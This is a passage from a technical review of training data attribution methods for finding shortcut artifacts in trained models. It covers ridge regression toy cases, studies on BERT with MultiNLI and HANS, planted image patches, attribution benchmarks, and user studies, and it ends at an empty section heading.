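Han and colleagues' test can rule out that a model uses an artifact only if every artifact a model uses is unusually common among the influential examples. They called this a necessary condition. It fails even in a regression small enough to solve by hand, where every effect is known exactly, and it failed for most attribution methods on an image network with a planted shortcut.

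### Many examples that teach the same thing

Suppose that N training examples all have the artifact and the label 1, and that the model predicts w when the artifact is present and 0 when it is absent. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error. With a penalty of strength 1, training minimises

$$\tfrac{N}{2}(1-w)^2+\tfrac12 w^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

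Removing one example lowers the weight to (N − 1)/N, a change of 1/(N(N + 1)).

| N | Weight on the artifact | Change after removing one example | Change after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.990 |

The model relies on the artifact about twice as much with 100 examples as with one. But an example has an effect of 0.5 when it is the only one, which is about 5,000 times the effect of one example among 100.

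A small effect keeps an example out of the top ranks only if other examples have larger effects. For example, suppose the training set contains ten examples besides the 100 with the artifact, each with the label 0.01 and a feature that no other example has. With the same penalty, each of these rare features gets a weight of 0.005. For a test input with the artifact and all ten rare features, the prediction is 0.990 + 0.050 = 1.040, so the artifact accounts for 95% of it. But removing one of the new examples changes the prediction by 0.005, about 50 times as much as removing an example with the artifact. The ten most influential examples are therefore the ten without the artifact, although 91% of the training set has it. Ranking the examples by influence score instead of by the effect of removal gives the same order.

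Real datasets probably have this problem too. MultiNLI contains 2,158 entailment pairs with complete overlap, and each one probably adds little to what BERT learns from the others. Redundancy may also explain why the methods that Yu and colleagues tested got worse at finding a fact's source documents when there were many of them.

Koh and colleagues also note that removing one point from a cluster might hardly change a model, even when removing the whole cluster would change it. This is one reason summed scores can underestimate the effect of removing a group. In the regression, the effects of removing each of the 100 examples separately add up to only 0.01, about a hundredth of the effect of removing them all.

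*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which adding up individual scores overestimates the effect of near-duplicates. Either error can occur, depending on the starting point. The first artifact example added to an empty training set raises the weight by 0.5. Multiplying that by 100 gives 50, far more than the actual 0.990.

To correct this, the paper adds a term for each pair of examples in the group. In the regression, the natural pairwise term is the second-order term of a Taylor expansion. This term closes about half the gap between the summed influence scores and the actual effect when 50 of the 100 examples are removed, but only 1% of the gap when all 100 are removed. Such a correction may therefore work well for moderate removals and still miss most of the whole group's contribution to a shortcut.

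Tailor and colleagues choose influential examples as a set instead of using sums. They approximate the network with a statistical model whose uncertainty about each output can be measured. They then pick examples one at a time, each time taking the one that most reduces the uncertainty for the test input. A near-duplicate of an example already picked reduces it little, so the method picks a dissimilar one instead.

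This makes the selected set less repetitive but a count of artifacts harder to interpret. In the regression with 110 examples, the method would pick one example for each of the eleven features before picking a second one with the artifact, so the artifact would appear only once in the first eleven picks, even though it accounts for nearly the whole prediction.

### Examples that the model already fits

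Influence scores are proportional to the residual, so examples that follow a learned shortcut can score close to zero, and the highest-ranked examples can be those that the shortcut gets wrong.

For the overlap rule, these are non-entailment pairs with high overlap and entailment pairs with low overlap. The table gives invented numbers for a high-overlap test input that the model labels "entailment". It uses the logistic regression formula with H as the identity matrix. In this example, the test input shares two features with the high-overlap pairs and one with the low-overlap pair. The last column leaves out the test input's own residual, which is the same in every row.

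| Training pair | Probability of its correct label | Residual | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | 0.999 | 0.001 | supports, 0.002 |
| Low overlap, entailment | 0.60 | 0.40 | supports, 0.40 |
| High overlap, non-entailment | 0.05 | 0.95 | opposes, 1.90 |

The pair that follows the rule ranks far below an entailment pair without the artifact. An investigator who reads only the supporting examples might therefore find *less* overlap than in a random sample. The opposing examples would still have high overlap, so a measure that covers both ends of the ranking, like Han and colleagues' quadratic curve, is more likely to detect the shortcut. But this requires exceptions to the rule in the training data, such as the 261 in MultiNLI. If an artifact occurs with only one label, as planted artifacts often do, the opposing examples may not contain it either.

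K and Søgaard compare the situation with support vector machines, linear classifiers that depend mostly on the training examples near the boundary between classes. Typical examples lie further away and matter less. K and Søgaard argue that even an identical copy of a test input need not be the most influential training example for it, unless the model has memorised its training data.

In principle, the inverse Hessian can offset small residuals. If only well-fitted examples contain the artifact, the loss is nearly flat in the direction of the artifact's weight, so H⁻¹ magnifies any gradient in that direction. Damping can undo this. For example, in a logistic regression, 0.6% of the training examples might have the artifact, coded as 1, each with a residual of 0.001. A damping constant of 0.003, the value Han and colleagues used, would then cut these examples' effect on the artifact's weight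 to about 1/500 of its undamped size. The numbers for BERT would differ.

Another remedy is to remove the residual from the score. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the problem the low-loss penalty. They were looking for training examples that an attacker had planted to cause a particular prediction, which is much like looking for the source of a planted shortcut. They rescaled each gradient to length 1, as gradient cosine does, and also tested normalising only the part of the gradient that comes from the loss. The narrower correction did better when they trained one model on two datasets, while the full one did better on poisoned text.

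The residual problem also affects TracIn's sum over the training run, so they rescale the test gradient as well. Otherwise, steps at which the test input already has a low loss would count for little. TracIn has one advantage over scores computed at the end of training, because its early checkpoints can come from before the model learned the shortcut.

Neither approach fully solves the redundancy problem. Without the ridge penalty, the 100 artifact examples contribute equally to raising their weight from 0 to 1, so a full TracIn sum for the prediction gives each of them 0.01, the same score as each of the ten rare examples. With the penalty, gradient cosine also gives all 110 examples the same score. With the scores tied, the artifact is on average only as common at the top of the ranking as in the training set.

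### Shortcuts from pretraining

Developers pretrain many models on a large dataset and then fine-tune them on a smaller one, but attribution often scores only the fine-tuning examples. If a model learned a shortcut during pretraining, the examples it learned from will not appear in the ranking.

The ridge regression can represent this if the penalty pulls the weight towards a pretrained value w₀ instead of zero. The trained weight becomes

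$$w=\frac{N+w_0}{N+1}.$$

If pretraining has already set the weight to 1, the fine-tuning examples with the artifact have zero residuals and therefore zero influence scores. Removing all of them leaves the weight at 1. If pretraining set it to 0.9, fine-tuning on 100 examples raises it to 0.999, and removing them all only brings it back to 0.9.

Han and colleagues scored 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, but BERT had already been pretrained on much more text. One of its pretraining tasks was to judge whether two passages were consecutive, and shared words help with that. BERT may therefore have begun learning the overlap rule during pretraining, and scores for MultiNLI pairs could not show this.

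Attribution over pretraining data is possible (Chang and colleagues searched 365 million passages), but it requires access to the data and a lot of computation. An investigator who lacks either can at least test the pretrained model for the artifact before fine-tuning. For a classifier, this might mean training only a new output layer on data in which the artifact is uninformative, then editing inputs to see whether the predictions still depend on the artifact.

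### The effect of the whole group

A weaker version of the necessity claim still holds. If a model learned from data to rely on an artifact, some group of training examples must be jointly responsible, and training without that group should reduce the reliance. The group may include pretraining data and may contain no example with a high attribution score.

Group effects may also be closer to what developers want to know. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who build or use machine learning systems. One developer of medical models doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted relevant data at a "collection level".

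Removing training examples can change how much a model relies on a shortcut without changing its answer. A model might use both overlap and real entailment to label a pair correctly. Retrained without the overlap examples, it could give the same answer from entailment alone. An investigator therefore needs to edit the overlap in the test input and compare how much the edit changes the model's output before and after retraining.

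Removing only part of the group may not reveal the group's effect. In the ridge regression, a model trained without 90 of the 100 artifact examples still has a weight of 0.909 on the artifact. Examples without the artifact can also contribute to the shortcut. K and Søgaard point out that examples of one class help a model recognise another by contrast, so low-overlap pairs with other labels may help teach BERT that overlap means entailment.

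All this requires an investigator to know which artifact defines the group. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model often has no such candidate.

### When the investigator does not know the artifact

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations of a network's predictions can reveal a shortcut that the engineer checking it doesn't know about. In their hypothetical example, the network grades arthritis from knee X-rays and relies on a hospital tag printed on some of them.

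The researchers used three image tasks: assigning hand X-rays to five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty (12,282 training images); grading arthritis in 5,778 knee X-rays; and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted three artifacts in the images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They paired each artifact with a single class, such as pre-puberty for the hand X-rays. They trained a small six-layer network and the larger ResNet-50, with five random seeds for each condition.

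They then checked whether the models really used the artifacts. For an artifact that goes with class j, their spurious score is

$$P\big[\hat y(x\text{ with the artifact})=j\ \big|\ \hat y(x\text{ without it})\neq j\big].$$

The score is the share of images the model had put in another class that switch to class j when the artifact is added. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for some artifact, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class. This test repeats an input edit over many images and provides the independent evidence of reliance that Han and colleagues' experiment lacked.

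Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations from these models in three ways:

- Known artifact: how closely does a faulty model's explanation of an image with the artifact match one that credits only the artifact?
- Cause for concern: how similar are the explanations from faulty and normal models for images *without* the artifact? If they are very similar, nothing would alert a user to the fault.
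- False alarm: how similar are the explanations from normal and faulty models for images *with* the artifact? If they are very similar, a user might suspect a normal model.

They applied these measures to saliency maps, concept scores (estimates of how much a class depends on a user-supplied concept) and rankings of training examples by influence. For the rankings, they adapted one of Hanawa and colleagues' tests and measured the share of top-ranked examples with the test image's true class. They used a statistical test to decide whether the distribution of this share differed between two models.

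#### What the rankings revealed

When the test image contained the artifact, whether tag, stripes or blur, more of the top-ranked training images had it in the faulty models than in the normal ones. There was no significant difference between the models for test images without the artifact. An engineer who did not know about the tag and inspected only untagged X-rays would have had no warning from the rankings.

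This second result means that ordinary-looking rankings for a few test inputs are weak evidence that a model is sound, since a faulty model may classify an untagged X-ray by its bones. It does not refute Han and colleagues' claim, which concerns predictions that use the artifact. The absence of an artifact can also affect a prediction. A model that has seen a tag on every pre-puberty image may reject that class because an image has no tag.

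The share of top-ranked examples from the correct class went up in the faulty models, so a developer who judged explanations by same-class agreement would have trusted these models more.

This may be the same finding as the higher share of tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of placing the tag on every pre-puberty image. The tagged images among the top examples are then exactly the pre-puberty images, so the shares of tagged and pre-puberty images must rise together. Even a method that used only labels would find the tag. Tagging only half of the class would have allowed a comparison of tagged and untagged images with the same label.

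On the false-alarm measure, the test found no significant difference in same-class agreement between the rankings from normal and faulty models for images with the artifact. This result does not support using the measure to tell the two kinds of model apart. The rankings may still have differed, and a count of labels would miss a difference in the artifacts themselves.

Saliency maps had a different weakness. On hand X-rays, maps from the faulty models matched the tag's location fairly well, with average similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is identical. For the blur, the average was only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also highlighted the tag in normal models that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61.

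#### What people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on artifacts. Each participant saw the model's predictions, alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using the model. The table gives the median ratings.

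| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower the rating of the faulty model more than that of the normal one. People who saw influential examples gave a median rating of 3 in all four conditions. Without a warning, this was one point lower for both normal and faulty models than the rating from people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more cautious in general without helping them tell the models apart.

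A warning didn't help people who saw influential examples, even though the rankings contained the artifact when the test image did. Only concept scores combined with a warning led people to reject the faulty model. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and oddly, people who got a warning but no explanation scored the faulty model higher than the normal one. Small differences between cells therefore deserve little weight, but the row for influential examples shows no difference at all.

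#### How far the results reach

The experiments covered only images. Shortcuts in text might be easier to spot when they involve repeated words, but harder when they involve grammatical patterns, which can be as inconspicuous as a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also computed influence for a simpler model instead of the networks themselves. They compressed the activations from all of a network's layers into 1,000 numbers, trained a logistic regression on them to imitate the network's output, and scored the training images by their influence on the regression. The regression's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The regression also treats the activations as fixed, so the scores don't reflect how training images shaped them. If the tag mainly affected what the early layers learned, the scores could miss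 some of its effect.

The choice of attribution method is less of a worry, because the rankings for 150 test images had average correlations of 0.88 and 0.76 with those from two other methods, one of them TracIn. Neither problem affects the broader point that people need a way to find candidate artifacts before they can count them.

Adebayo and colleagues considered an automatic approach that cuts images into segments and tests each as a possible concept. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

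Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline starts from correlations in the training data, so it can suggest a candidate shortcut without influential examples. However, it can find only attributes it can describe and measure.

### Benchmarks with planted shortcuts

Researchers also use planted shortcuts to compare attribution methods. Leave-one-out effects are very noisy, so quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* presents practical tasks with known answers as an alternative, such as finding the training examples that taught the model a planted shortcut.

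Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical benchmark in *quanda*, a software library for evaluating attribution methods. They added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned a network on the altered collection. The benchmark then takes test pictures with the box and ranks all training pictures by their attribution scores for the model's answer. To make sure that the model is using the shortcut, users can leave out test pictures on which the box probably had no effect.

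The result is the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of pictures up to that point that have the box, and recall is the share of all boxed training pictures found by then. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if every picture with the box ranks above every picture without it, and for a random ranking it roughly equals the share of boxed pictures in the training set.

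Random ranking is too easy a baseline, however. A method that ranked all the pomegranates first, in random order, would score about 0.2 without detecting the box, because a fifth of them have the box. A score of 0.2 therefore shows only that the method ranks examples with the right label higher.

quanda also offers a smaller version for handwritten digits. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* uses it to compare five methods on a network that has learned to read any digit with a white box as a zero. Planted shortcuts have the further advantage that experimenters can vary how common the artifact is, as Bacha and George did with a patch on pictures of dogs.

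#### One method succeeded where others failed

In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AwA2, a set of animal photographs. They added a small box or a frame to some training images of one class, the shortcut class. For the test, they added the same box or frame to images from other classes and kept those that the network then assigned to the shortcut class.

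On the animal photographs, the paper's own method, DualDA, got a perfect score. A related method called Representer Points got 0.2, and the other seven, including TracIn, TRAK and three versions of influence functions, failed almost completely.

A case like this refutes the necessity claim for a given attribution method. The network used a planted shortcut, which probably decided its answers on the test images, yet most methods did not rank the responsible examples near the top. An investigator using one of those methods would have been wrong to take the missing pattern as proof that the network had not used the shortcut.

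Small residuals cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient cosine cancels them and also failed. Implementation choices may explain some of the failures. Yolcu and colleagues compressed the gradients for TracIn, Grad-Dot and gradient cosine to 128 numbers per image, which may have discarded information about the box. They also used only the last layer for one version of influence functions.

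DualDA's results show that well-fitted examples can disappear from a ranking. The method replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, which is trained to score the correct class of each training image at least 1 higher than any other class. An image that exceeds this margin contributes nothing to the fitted weights, so its attribution score is exactly zero. A setting called C limits how much any single image can contribute. Few images have nonzero scores when C is large, and lowering C spreads the weight over more images.

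On the handwritten digits, DualDA found the shortcut images perfectly when C was 10⁻⁹, but failed to find them when C was 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹. Yolcu and colleagues suggest that DualDA needs many images with nonzero scores to find all the shortcut images.

The perfect score may say less about training effects than it seems to. When C is small enough, no image reaches the required lead, and all images with the predicted label contribute equally. If fᵢ and f_test are the activations before the last layer, the score of each such image is

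$$\tau_i=C\,f_i^{\top}f_{\text{test}},$$

so the method ranks images of the predicted class by how similar their activations are to those of the test image. This is probably close to what happened at 10⁻⁹. It would find boxed images whenever the network encodes the box strongly, whether or not the output depends on it.

Yolcu and colleagues found that smaller values of C improved shortcut detection on the digits but worsened the linear datamodelling score, which measures how accurately a method predicts the results of retraining. For the animal photographs and CIFAR-10, smaller values improved the score. Because they knew the artifact, they could choose the C that best detected it, but an investigator who doesn't know the artifact can't choose C this way.

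#### The assumption behind the scoring

Yolcu and colleagues reason that if adding the box makes the network choose the shortcut class, "the perturbed training samples should be most influential". The premise is about the test image, and their choice of images supports it well. The support would be stronger if they had also excluded images that the network already assigned to the shortcut class without the box, as Adebayo and colleagues did in their spurious score. The conclusion, about the training samples, is the necessity claim.

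If many training images teach the same shortcut, removing any one of them may have little effect. A method that estimated these leave-one-out effects perfectly could therefore rank the boxed images low and do badly on the benchmark. The benchmark score measures how useful a method is for finding planted artifacts, so a low score does not show that the method's estimates are wrong. To check whether they are, experimenters could retrain the network without individual boxed images, then without all of them, and compare both effects with the attribution scores.

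The benchmark also does not penalize false alarms. It tests only images on which the shortcut appears to work, so a method that always ranked boxed images first would get a perfect score even if it did the same for a network that ignored the box. Experimenters could check for this by training a second network on images in which the same box appears equally often in every class.

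## Finding which part of an influential example matters

When BERT labels a HANS pair "entailment", the most influential training pair may be one that repeats a sentence word for word. That pair could be influential because of the shared words, the valid inference or just the length of the sentences. Training-feature attribution tries to separate these explanations by scoring the individual words or pixels in a training example.

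The simplest version takes the influence score of a training example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ and differentiates it with respect to that input:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\,\mathcal I(z_{\text{test}},x_i,y_i).$$

If the derivative is large for some pixel, a small change to that pixel would greatly change the example's influence on the test prediction. Koh and Liang used this derivative in 2017 to design harmful changes to training images. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used it to look for artifacts in text in their paper on combining feature and instance attribution. They differentiated with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, and averaged the result to get one signed score per token.

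### What the derivative measures

The eight-example regression shows why this can help. For the test input with both features, a training example's influence was r(c + 2a), where c is the core feature, a is the artifact and r is the residual. The eight scores were the same whether the model gave the artifact a weight of 0 or 0.5. But the residual, y − w_c c − w_a a, also depends on the input, so the derivatives contain the model's weights:

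$$\frac{\partial\mathcal I}{\partial c}=r-(c+2a)\,w_c,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal I}{\partial a}=2r-(c+2a)\,w_a.$$

For the training example with c = 1, a = 1 and r = 0.2, the derivative for the artifact is 0.4 if the model ignores the artifact and −1.1 if the model gives it a weight of 0.5. The derivative for the core feature is −2.8 in both cases. Differentiating the score therefore gives some information about the model's reliance on the artifact that the score does not.

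It is not a clean measure, though. The 0.4 comes only from the resemblance between the training example and the test input. The signs are also easy to misread. The features the model relies on have negative derivatives here, because strengthening one leaves less of the label unexplained and so reduces the example's influence. With gradient cosine, which cancels the size of the residual, the derivatives would be identical for the two models.

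### Three ways to summarise the scores

Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose three ways to present the results. One is a heatmap of the most supporting and most opposing training examples, with each token shaded by its score. Readers have to find the pattern themselves, so the heatmap suits artifacts that no single word can express, such as word overlap.

One way to find artifacts that consist of particular words is to take the examples in the top and bottom few percent of the influence ranking, pick the highest-scoring token in each, and count how often each token comes up.

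The remaining option is a logistic regression that learns to tell the most influential examples from the least influential by the words they contain. Words with large weights are associated with high influence. This classifier needs no derivative, but if the most influential examples mostly share a label, words typical of that label will get large weights even if they did not contribute to the influence.

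### Film ratings

The first tests used artifacts that other researchers had already reported. IMDB film reviews sometimes include a rating such as "8/10", which a sentiment classifier can use instead of the rest of the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. Edits to the ratings confirmed that BERT used them. Removing the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, subtracting it from 10 flipped 34%, and replacing it with the most misleading extreme flipped 38%.

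For each test review, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five top tokens. Saliency on the test review itself put such a number in the top five in 64% of cases with plain gradients and in 78% with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The table gives the results for tokens in the training examples, ranked either by relative influence or by how close their activations are to those of the test input (nearest neighbours). It also includes a test on HANS, described below. All figures are percentages.

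| Token scores | IMDB, nearest neighbours | IMDB, relative influence | HANS, nearest neighbours | HANS, relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal | | 0 | | 32.0 |
| Plain gradients | 84 | 98 | 71.6 | 37.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 53 | 78 | 80.9 | 39.5 |
| Word classifier | 99 | 48 | | |

The best result on IMDB, 99%, came from nearest neighbours and the word classifier, without influence scores. Relative influence with plain gradients did almost as well. The 0% for relative influence alone should not count heavily against it, because every token was counted equally, so common words presumably filled the list.

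The variation between combinations is a bigger concern. The word classifier was the best choice with nearest neighbours and the worst with relative influence. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on the test reviews but worse on the training reviews. Someone looking for an unknown artifact could not know which combination to trust.

The hit rates are also weak evidence about individual predictions. The best methods put a rating in the top five for nearly every review, but even the harshest edit flipped only 38% of the predictions, though the probabilities fell in other cases too. The methods can identify an artifact that the model uses, but not the reviews in which that artifact determined the prediction.

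### Word overlap

Saliency on the test input does not help find the overlap rule in HANS. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so even a perfect method would highlight only shared words. MultiNLI hypotheses usually contain some words that the premise lacks, so a training pair's top-scoring token is more informative if it occurs in both sentences.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how often this happened for HANS pairs that BERT wrongly labelled "entailment". The rate was 16.7% for a random baseline and reached 80.9% with nearest neighbours and integrated gradients. With relative influence, it was at most 39.5%. Most of that gain over the baseline came from the choice of training pairs, since treating all tokens in the influential pairs equally gave 32.0% and the token scores added only 6 to 8 points.

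The 80.9% is hard to interpret because there is no such baseline for nearest neighbours. The group's earlier comparison of attribution methods found more overlap in the nearest neighbours of such mistakes than in random training pairs (0.57 against 0.40), so even a token picked at random from these neighbours would often occur in both sentences.

A shared word is also weak evidence for the overlap rule specifically, because a model that had learned to compare the meanings of the two sentences would need their shared words too.

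### New artifacts in tweets and questions

The more ambitious use is to find artifacts that nobody has reported. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to tweets in African-American English, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for possible causes in a BERT model trained on 5,000 labelled tweets. They learned nothing useful from reading the influential tweets for misclassified examples. They then counted the top tokens, leaving out words from a hate-speech lexicon because those are real signs of toxicity.

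The candidate tokens from saliency on the test tweets were a full stop, *you*, *@*, *the*, a colon and *&*. Those from training-feature attribution were *@*, *white*, *trash*, *!*, *you* and *is*. Each candidate was checked by replacing it with a blank marker and counting how many predictions flipped.

| Masked token | Predictions flipped | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| *white* | 33.3% | training tweets |
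| *you* | 13.6% | both |
| *the* | 12.7% | test tweets |
| *is* | 12.5% | training tweets |
| full stop | 12.1% | test tweets |
| colon | 11.1% | test tweets |
| *@* | 10.5% | both |
| *!* | 7.6% | training tweets |
| *&* | 7.1% | test tweets |
| *trash* | 5.0% | training tweets |
| random token | 1.8% | |

Every candidate token flipped more predictions than a random token did, which supports the claim that the model relies on these tokens. But the edits don't show that training-feature attribution has an advantage over test-tweet saliency. The six tokens from training-feature attribution flipped 13.8% of predictions on average, compared with 11.2% for the six from saliency, but the first average drops to 9.8% without *white*.

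*White* is a doubtful artifact because it came up together with *trash*. "White trash" is an insult, so masking either word can remove real evidence of toxicity. The punctuation marks are more convincing artifacts, because masking an exclamation mark rarely changes whether a tweet is abusive.

The other new finding comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where the most influential training questions for test questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" tended to take that form too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained the word classifier on the ten most and ten least influential examples for each test question containing *same*, and for half of those questions, *same* had one of the ten largest weights.

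They then reworded the questions in two ways. "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, so no answers should change, but 10% did. "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should change, but only 23% did. They conclude that the model may use the form of the question in a way that doesn't match its meaning.

The second edit shows that the model largely ignored the difference between *same* and *different*. But the first edit changed the form of the question without changing 90% of the answers, which is evidence against strong reliance on the exact form. The model may have answered mostly from the passage, or from the two things named. The influential questions could share the form simply because they resemble the test question. As the paper acknowledges in a footnote, the form is not associated with a particular answer in BoolQ, so it isn't an artifact by the paper's definition.

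### Can people find the artifact?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a user study with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. They planted three kinds of artifact in IMDB reviews. In the first, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as *cinematic* or *regular*, into positive reviews. In the second, they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names. In the third, they left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

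Each student did three tasks, each with a different artifact and a different kind of explanation. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified. They could also type in their own text to see how the model responded.

| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Saliency on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
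| Training-feature attribution | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The clearest result is that influential examples were not enough on their own. Most students gave up early. Full reviews are long, and one added adjective is easy to miss. This result fits the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which influential examples didn't help people tell faulty models from normal ones.

The advantage of training-feature attribution over saliency is much less certain. With only nine students, randomly pairing explanations with artifacts could easily have given one explanation the easier tasks. The students also tried more inputs with training-feature attribution. Each trial was itself an input edit, so some of the benefit may have come from testing guesses. Even then, the explanations would have helped by supplying guesses worth testing.

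The conditions were also favourable, because the students knew they were looking for specific words linked to a label and saw only reviews that the model had misclassified.

### The need for the right test inputs

Someone has to choose those inputs. All the IMDB test reviews contained a rating, and HANS was designed around word overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call their approach's dependence on a good validation set its biggest caveat, and suggest that annotators could build difficult test cases interactively.

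They also warn that choosing test reviews with ratings makes comparisons with simple counts unfair. A standard measure of association between words and labels ranked one rating among its top five tokens for the whole IMDB training set. It used no test reviews, whereas the attribution methods used 100 reviews chosen because they had ratings.

Training-feature attribution can loosen this requirement because it can reveal a feature of a training example even if the test input lacks that feature. Saliency on a test input can only highlight what the input contains.

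### A red patch that the test image lacks

Bacha and George demonstrated this with images. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square and often mistook sheep for cows in test images without it. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the problem. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the saliency map for the most influential one highlighted the square.

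The ranking alone would prove little, because the square was part of the sheep class and any method that favours a shared label would retrieve it. The map adds some evidence because it highlights the square rather than the sheep. But it may mostly show what the network uses to classify the training image. Without the square, the network might classify that sheep as a cow, and the gradient for the image would change. Running Grad-CAM on the training image could therefore have revealed the square too, but Bacha and George ran it only on the test image.

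Two other examples suggest that the maps are not just ordinary saliency maps. One training image showed a dog and a person, and the other showed a cat and a person. In each, the map highlighted whichever of the two appeared in the test image.

The sheep experiment still required a test image that the network got wrong. An investigator who looked only at correctly classified images would have had less reason to study the training images.

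### Exact credit in a two-feature regression

Bacha and George illustrate a correct answer with a two-feature ridge regression in which the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All training examples but one have x₂ = 0, so the model can learn about the second feature only from the remaining example, (0, c).

The prediction for a test input x\* is an exact sum of credits, one for each feature k of each training example i:

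$$\hat y(x_*)=\sum_i\sum_k y_i\,x_{ik}\,(A x_*)_k,\qquad A=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where the rows of X are the training inputs and λ is the strength of the penalty. For the test input (0, t), all credits are zero except the one for the second feature of the exceptional example, which equals the whole prediction, tc²/(c² + λ).

This case is too easy to test the method, because the exceptional example has only one nonzero feature. The eight-example regression is harder. Without a penalty, the training example with both features and y = 1.2 gets a credit of 0.15 for its core feature and 0.30 for the artifact. The artifact gets two-thirds of the example's credit, even though the model gives it no weight. That zero weight shows only in the sum over the training set, where the artifact's credits of 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 cancel, while the core feature's credits add up to 1.

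Feature scores for a few top examples can therefore mislead even when they are exact. In this regression, a feature's credits summed over all training examples equal its contribution to the prediction, but only because the two features are uncorrelated. With correlated features, even a feature that is zero in the test input can get a nonzero total. The gradient maps that Bacha and George use for deep networks don't add up to the prediction.

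### Testing the maps on CIFAR-10

To check whether the highlighted pixels matter, Bacha and George trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and held back a tenth of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 held-back images whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity to the test image's gradient. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. They then took one training step on the result and measured the change in the loss on the test image. As a control, they repeated the procedure but kept the same number of random pixels instead.

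| Pixels kept | Loss change, top pixels | Loss change, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The top pixels reduced the loss more than random pixels did at every level below 100%, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. So the maps contain information about which pixels would help the test prediction.

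Random pixels are a weak control. They are scattered over the image and destroy its shapes, while the top pixels of a smoothed map probably form connected areas. Random connected areas, or the pixels chosen by ordinary saliency, would have been a harder test. In the middle column, 10% of the pixels helped more than 50% did, which also suggests that the network responds unpredictably to images with large parts missing. Because the network had never trained on these images, the test measures what it would learn from them, not what it had already learned.

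### More patches, more attribution

In another experiment, Bacha and George varied how common the artifact was. They trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps. They then added the same square to test images of ships. As the square became more common in training, the networks increasingly mistook these ships for dogs. The networks could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training images of dogs had it.

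For five of the patched ships at each step, they took the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer and measured the share of the top 10% of pixels inside the square. This share rose with the proportion of patched dogs, so attribution to the patch increased with the network's reliance on it.

Part of the increase comes from which images are selected. When few training dogs have the square, few of the ten images can contain it, and in the rest the measurement covers an ordinary corner of the picture. Measuring only training images with the square would separate this effect from which pixels the maps highlight. Training a network with the square on equal shares of dogs, ships and cars would show how strongly the maps highlight a bright square that doesn't help distinguish the classes.

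Saliency methods introduce their own errors. The gradients of deep networks can change sharply between images that look identical, so Bacha and George average each map over many noisy copies of the training image, usually about 50. They leave open whether the noise they remove reflects something real in the network. They also cite earlier findings that some saliency methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for the same network with randomised parameters. An investigator should therefore repeat the map on a randomised network, and distrust the original map if the suspected artifact still stands out.

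### Matching parts of the test and training inputs

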